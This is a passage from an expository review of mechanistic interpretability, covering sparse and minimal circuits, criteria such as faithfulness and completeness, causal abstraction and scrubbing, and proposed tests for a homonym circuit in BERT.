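Another approach is to train a new model whose circuits are simple enough to follow. The smallest examples do only one task. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models with no feed-forward layers to read three names, one of them repeated, and produce the one that occurred only once. A single head could not do better than guess between the two names. With two heads in one layer, the model was always right. One head's output mainly represented the sum of the two names and the other's mainly their difference:

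$$(\text{correct} + \text{incorrect}) + (\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}) = 2 \times \text{correct}$$

The same arithmetic could select the meaning of a homonym. If the input vector for "bat" is roughly the sum of a club vector and an animal vector, as the formula of Arora and colleagues suggests, a component that adds the club vector minus the animal vector would leave only the club meaning. Training a tiny encoder on invented homonyms, with exactly known frequencies for each meaning, could show whether a model learns this solution. BERT might still use a different one, since GPT-2 small solves a natural-language version of the names task through a longer chain of heads, and Adhikari suggests that learning many tasks at once makes circuits more complicated.

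The weight-sparse models that Mossing worked on are less specialised, since they learn to predict Python code in general. In the sparsest ones, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights each have a recognisable function, unlike the weights in an ordinary model.

Researchers can also use a readable circuit to predict a model's mistakes. One of the sparse models determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Both the sparse model and ordinary models of similar ability made this mistake. A readable circuit for homonyms would allow a similar test. For example, if a sparse encoder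 averaged the evidence for each meaning over the whole sentence, researchers could add irrelevant words to "The wooden bat was ___" and see whether BERT's predictions also become less certain.

To connect the two kinds of model more closely, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values before every attention and feed-forward layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second task, which depended on the first word of a line of code.

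These were preliminary tests on a four-layer decoder. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. BERT-Base has 110 million parameters. A sparse encoder bridged to BERT might therefore have to cover only a narrow set of sentences, such as short ones with homonyms. If it contained a signal for the meaning of "bat", researchers could switch that signal from club to animal, translate the change into BERT's vector for "bat", and check whether "asleep" becomes more likely than "broken".

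## What counts as a successful explanation

Suppose someone has traced the prediction in "The wooden bat was ___" to a dozen attention heads and a few hundred neurons in BERT. To count as an explanation, this set has to behave as the whole network does, include everything important and contain nothing superfluous. *Interpretability in the Wild* turned these requirements into formulas for a simpler task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once.

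### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ the circuit. To run the circuit on its own, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with an average output. They then measured $F$, the log-odds of the right name against the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. The circuit is faithful if the following gap is small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The whole model scored 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's score.

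This percentage ignores what the model can do with every component ablated. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a version that subtracts this baseline, $F(\varnothing)$:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

If the full model scores 3.0, the fully ablated model 0.2 and the circuit alone 2.6, faithfulness is $2.4 / 2.8$, or about 0.86. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model's score, and a higher value means it outperforms the model.

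A circuit can match the model's average score and still make large errors on individual sentences. In the invented figures for "bat", the model's log-odds for the right answer were 3.7 after "wooden" and 2.7 after "hungry", an average of 3.2. A circuit that gave 6.4 after "wooden" and 0 after "hungry" would have the same average and so look perfectly faithful, but it could not choose between "broken" and "asleep" for the animal. Researchers should therefore compare the circuit with the model sentence by sentence.

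Faithfulness also can't show whether a circuit is complete. Suppose heads A and B both copy "wooden" to "bat", and either one is enough. The model scores 3.0, and so does a circuit that contains A but not B. If we now remove A from both, the circuit's score drops to 0.2, but the model's stays at 3.0 because B still works. A complete circuit has to keep behaving like the model after any such removal. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, this difference should be small:

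$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Here, removing A gives a difference of 2.8, so the circuit is faithful but incomplete.

Adding B fixes this, but now removing either head from the circuit changes nothing, as if neither were necessary. The minimality criterion allows for such cases. For every part $v$, there has to be some set $K$ of other parts whose removal makes $v$ important, so that this difference is large:

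$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

When B has already been removed, removing A lowers the score from 3.0 to 0.2, so A belongs in the circuit. B belongs in it by the same argument.

GPT-2 small has redundancy of this kind. When the researchers removed all the heads that normally copy the right name to the end of the sentence, the log-odds fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. After they added these backup heads to the circuit, removing random sets of heads, or all heads of one type, affected the circuit and the model about equally. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. This circuit, one of the best studied in any language model, is therefore fairly faithful but clearly incomplete.

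A simpler circuit without the backup heads came even closer to the model's score, with a gap of only 0.1, but random removals were enough to show that it was incomplete. Judged by faithfulness alone, the worse circuit would have looked better. Testing every removal is feasible only for small circuits, since a circuit with 12 parts has 4,096 subsets and one with 30 parts has over a billion.

### A partial success

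Few circuits meet all these criteria, but an incomplete one can still be informative. The docstring circuit, for example, helps a small decoder with four attention layers and no feed-forward layers predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Early heads link each argument to the one before it, and two heads in the last layer use these links to find and copy the right name.

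The researchers who found the circuit estimated that it recovers at most half of the model's performance. With eight heads, it chose the right name 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model and 17% for guessing. Measured by accuracy above chance, it would recover 64% of the model's performance, so the estimate depends on the measure.

Adding three more heads raised the circuit's accuracy to 58%, slightly above the full model's. But removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%. Some heads evidently reduce accuracy, so a circuit can match the model partly by leaving them out. The circuit probably includes the main route to the prediction, but not everything that affects it.

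### Testing an algorithm as well as its parts

A circuit can meet all three criteria even if researchers have misunderstood what its parts do. Causal abstraction tests that understanding. Researchers write down the algorithm they think the network follows and match each of its variables to a place in the network. They then swap the values at one of these places between two inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Geiger (2025) uses causal abstraction as a common framework for activation patching, circuit analysis and several related methods.

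*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) measures success by the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. In one example, a network answers all four inputs correctly but matches the algorithm on only 26 of 32 swaps (81.25%), so it gets the right answers by a partly different method. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that if every input is swapped only with itself, the measure is just ordinary accuracy. Only swaps between different inputs can therefore give further evidence about the method.

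*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) applied this kind of test to BERT on a word-meaning task, judging whether one sentence follows from another when they differ in one word. Someone who owns a pug owns a dog, but "not" reverses the inference, so someone who does not own a dog does not own a pug. The proposed algorithm determines which word is more general, then reverses the result if the sentence contains "not".

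After fine-tuning BERT on this task, the researchers could read the relation between the two words from almost every location they probed. They made about 7 million swaps, one for every pair of examples, at the most promising location, which was the changed word in the second sentence after layer 3. BERT behaved exactly as the algorithm predicted within groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. Groups this large would almost never arise by chance, but even the largest covered less than 4% of the examples. The algorithm could apply more widely, because BERT may store the relation in different places for different sentences and the search for groups was not exhaustive.

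The effort needed to test an algorithm grows quickly with the algorithm's size. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) tested one with 14 intermediate variables and looked for each variable in 11 of BERT's layers.

For "bat", the algorithm could have a single variable, the word's sense, which BERT computes from the cue and uses to fill the blank. Swapping the vector at "bat" between "The wooden bat was ___" and "The aluminium bat was ___" should not change the predictions for the blank, because "bat" means a club in both sentences. If the swap makes "varnished" less likely and "dented" more likely in the wooden-bat sentence, the vector also carries details of the cue. The algorithm would then need a second variable for those details, or the researchers would have to swap only the part of the vector that represents the sense.

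### Causal scrubbing

Causal abstraction often involves changing a variable and predicting the effect. Causal scrubbing instead involves making all the replacements that should have no effect if the explanation is right. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022).

Suppose the explanation is that an early head tells "bat" only whether the cue favours the club or the animal, and that a late head passes the result to the blank. A test on "The wooden bat was ___" would work like this:

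1. Replace the early head's output with its output for another club cue, such as "aluminium".
2. Replace the output of every component that the explanation treats as irrelevant with its output for a randomly chosen sentence, which may well be about a hungry bat.
3. Run the rest of BERT with all these replacements in place and measure how strongly it still prefers "broken".
4. Repeat this with many sentences and many random choices.

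If the preference survives, the explanation has passed a severe test, because the test removed every relationship that the explanation doesn't mention.

Redwood Research applied the method to a two-layer model that continues repeated phrases. The standard explanation preserved only 35% of the model's performance. The researchers then let information take several more paths, for example by allowing heads to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, which raised the figure to 86%. In another model, which checks whether brackets are balanced, one claim about the output heads preserved 88% of performance when combined with a second claim and 84% when combined with a third. All three claims together preserved 72%.

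Scores are generally hard to compare, as the last result illustrates. A more detailed explanation allows more replacements, so it has more chances to fail. The claim that ten particular heads matter may therefore score higher than a precise account of what each head does, even though the claim explains less.

Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. If every club cue names a material and every animal cue describes a living thing, then "the cue is a material" and "the bat is a club" allow the same replacements. Cues such as "baseball" and "fruit" would separate the two claims. The method can also accept an incomplete explanation, for instance when the omitted components only make the right answer less likely.

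### Scores depend on how researchers remove components

To remove a component, researchers have to replace it with something else, and the result can depend heavily on the replacement. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices researchers make when they do this, including whether to replace whole components or single connections, and at which token positions. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

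*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that setting neurons to zero can misleadingly suggest that they hold facts. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen3 decoder that answers multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Zeroing them reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. Their activity was nearly constant across questions, so the model depended on them but didn't use them to tell one capital from another.

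Neurons in BERT that don't distinguish between the two senses could mislead researchers in the same way. Setting their activations to zero might ruin the prediction after "The wooden bat", even though they respond the same way after "The hungry bat". Replacing their activations with their average avoids this, but the average has to come from a balanced set of sentences. If 80% of the sentences are about clubs, the average contains evidence for the club sense and helps any circuit tested on "wooden".

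Miller and colleagues conclude that the method of removal partly defines the task. If the replacement values come from the sentence with the other cue, the circuit has to account only for the choice between the two meanings, because everything the sentences share stays in place. If the replacement values are zeros, the circuit also has to account for how BERT processes grammar and word order. The first task is the relevant one for homonyms. A circuit's score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the replacement method, and a conclusion that holds under several methods is more convincing.

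### Several circuits can explain one behaviour

Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that a circuit is the only explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate, and found several different circuits that reproduced the same network's behaviour without error. Several incompatible algorithms also matched the same network on every swap, so causal abstraction doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either.

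Yavuz found something similar in ordinary language models, using two-step questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they have when the model answers only the first step. This often changed the model's preferred answer to that of the first step, for example from "Paris" to "France". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. For some questions where the full set changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This was true of 3 of 10 such questions for a Qwen model, 7 of 10 for a Llama model and 7 of 8 for a Gemma model.

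Whole layers can be interchangeable too. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers that must process a name before a model can recall a fact about the person, such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue. In 80.1% of cases for one model and 82.7% for another, the model could also recall the fact using a different set of layers.

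However, Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the alternative layers, though able to do the job under intervention, may never do it in an undisturbed run. Non-uniqueness also has limits. When Yavuz's models were more confident, separate subsets of neurons that could change the answer were less common, and in 9 of those 13 cases every pair of successful subsets shared at least one neuron. This pattern needs confirmation because the cut-off for confidence was chosen after looking at some of the data.

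For BERT, researchers could reasonably run the search several times with different settings and report the components that all the successful circuits share. If the circuits all include the same attention head carrying information from "wooden" to "bat" but contain different neurons, the claim about the head is much better supported than the claim about any of the neurons.

### Consistency and specificity

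Two studies that first appeared in May 2026 tested whether a circuit describes a task or only the examples used to find it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five decoders with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each example's circuit contained the 10% of components with the highest estimated effects. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits.

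They asked how much of each example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, and whether removing a task's own circuit did more damage than removing another task's:

| | Heads and whole feed-forward layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when the task's own circuit is removed | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

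Circuits made of large components were thus consistent from example to example, but they were hardly specific to their task. Circuits made of neurons were task-specific but varied between examples. Features from sparse autoencoders, which Li and Subramani tested in one model, behaved much like neurons. These results come from zeroing the components, but the conclusions also held when the components were replaced with averages.

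The search method also affected which circuit was found. Li and Subramani measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number in either. Circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while circuits that one of these methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Whole feed-forward layers account for much of the overlap between tasks, because almost every task needs them. In BERT-Base, the top 10% of components would be about 16 and could include all 12 feed-forward layers. We might learn almost nothing about homonyms from such a circuit, even if it were highly faithful.

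Li and Subramani also defend shared components. A network may reuse a few general operations for many tasks, and this reuse could be part of why it copes with new inputs. A homonym circuit can therefore include both general heads that move information from adjectives to nouns and neurons specific to one word, as long as the explanation distinguishes the general components from the word-specific ones.

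### Circuits that mix mechanisms

Rai and colleagues found that a faithful circuit can combine two unrelated mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, then looked for a single circuit in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
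| Both tasks mixed | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit fails on the other task's examples, so the tasks evidently depend on different mechanisms. The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, but its score does not show that it contains two mechanisms.

The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and tested 136 pairs of variants in three models. Each variant's circuit also worked for the other in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked for the other variant, and in 7 neither did. In one model, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

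A dataset that combined the noun and verb uses of "pack" with the two noun senses of "bat" could mislead researchers in the same way. The resulting circuit might mix a mechanism for grammar with one for meaning and still be faithful to the model on both words.

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by the connections that matter for each one, then finding a separate circuit for each group. This grouping cleanly separated different tasks and kept the two variants apart in all seven pairs where transfer had failed in both directions. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones, so the method provides better evidence that two mechanisms exist than that they don't.

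### Whether a circuit generalises to other models

A circuit found in one trained BERT model could also be an accident of that model's training. To test this, researchers must decide what counts as the same circuit in another model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways in which parts of two models can correspond. They may do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, occupy similar positions in the network, connect to other parts in the same way, or have similar weights.

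Trott tested two of these on heads that attend to the preceding token, using nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every run, after roughly 1,000 training steps. The development of this attention had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The heads' positions varied much more, as Rivière and Trott had found for heads that attend to cues.

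The study measured only where the heads attend, so it doesn't show that they do the same job in every run. Trott argues that generalising is still necessary even if automatic methods can find a new circuit for each model, because researchers would need a way to describe how the circuits resemble each other. For homonyms, a claim such as "an early head carries the cue, and a later feed-forward layer combines it with the noun" is more likely to hold for other BERT models than one that names a particular head and layer.

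### Tests for a homonym circuit

A convincing circuit for homonyms should pass the following tests, with the criteria for success fixed beforehand.

- **Unseen words.** Find the circuit with some homonyms and test it on others. The 2020 study of word relations in BERT similarly kept the substituted words in its training and test sets separate, so that the model could not succeed by memorising pairs. With the 38 homonyms in RAW-C, one could use 25 to find the circuit and 13 to test it. The attention heads should transfer to the new words, but neurons that combine "wooden" with "bat" need not.
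- **Cues before and after the word.** Find one circuit for cues before "bat" and another for cues after it, then test each on the other's sentences. If both fail, BERT probably has two mechanisms.
- **Other parts of speech.** Test the circuit with verb cues and with ambiguous verbs such as "stem". If it works only for adjectives before nouns, its description should say so.
- **Unambiguous control words.** Remove the circuit and compare the damage for "bat" with the damage for "chair". Equal damage would suggest that the part specific to ambiguity is still missing.
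- **Other training runs.** Repeat the search in copies of BERT trained from different random starting values. The same steps should recur in the same order, though not necessarily in the same layers.
- **Errors predicted in advance.** Use the circuit to work out which sentences BERT will get wrong, and only then run them.

The last test is the hardest to pass by adjusting the explanation afterwards. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, the circuit for names relied on detecting which name occurs twice, so the researchers predicted that GPT-2 would make more mistakes if an added sentence repeated the other name as well. The error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. It was 0.4% when the added sentence repeated the name that already occurred twice, so the extra length did not cause the increase. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort.

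Similarly, if to interpret "bat" BERT relies on a head that copies only the preceding word, it should favour "broken" in "The hungry wooden bat was ___" and "asleep" in "The wooden hungry bat was ___". If it uses evidence from the whole sentence, the order of the adjectives should matter much less. Because the sentences are odd, repeating both with "thing" in place of "bat" would be a useful control.

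### How complete an explanation should be

Researchers disagree about whether explanations need to be this thorough. Rai and colleagues (2026) say the field aims to reverse-engineer a model's mechanisms into understandable explanations. They want circuits whose boundaries follow the model's own computation, even where those boundaries don't match the tasks people have defined. Trott (2025) also sees the goal as general knowledge about mechanisms rather than descriptions of individual models. By this standard, a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.86 is still an incomplete explanation.

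One of the researchers who developed causal scrubbing later came to the opposite view, writing in a comment on the Redwood Research post, "I wish we'd never bothered with trying to produce faithful explanations". The researcher argued that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and that researchers should instead show that methods using a model's internals help with practical tasks.

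Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a practical test of this kind in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They looked for unexpected behaviour in language models and ran experiments to see which prompt changes would alter it. AI agents then had to predict the results. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that had read only the transcript. This is evidence against the usefulness of those tools, though they were not circuits. It also shows that the practical standard is not necessarily the easier one to meet.

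Li and Subramani take a position between the two. They think finding circuits can still be useful, but that the usual tests don't justify treating a circuit as a unique description of a task or as a precise way to control a model.

Researchers studying homonyms in BERT have good reason to aim for a nearly complete explanation. The model is small, the test sentences can be as short as eight tokens, and researchers know the right answers in advance. If they can't reach such an explanation here, they are unlikely to reach one for larger models and vaguer tasks. But a partial explanation could also be useful, for instance to someone whose search engine runs on a model like BERT and sometimes returns pages about animals to people shopping for sports equipment. To test its value, one group could use the circuit to predict the model's errors on new queries, and another could use only examples of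 the model's past errors. The circuit would have practical value if the first group's predictions were better.
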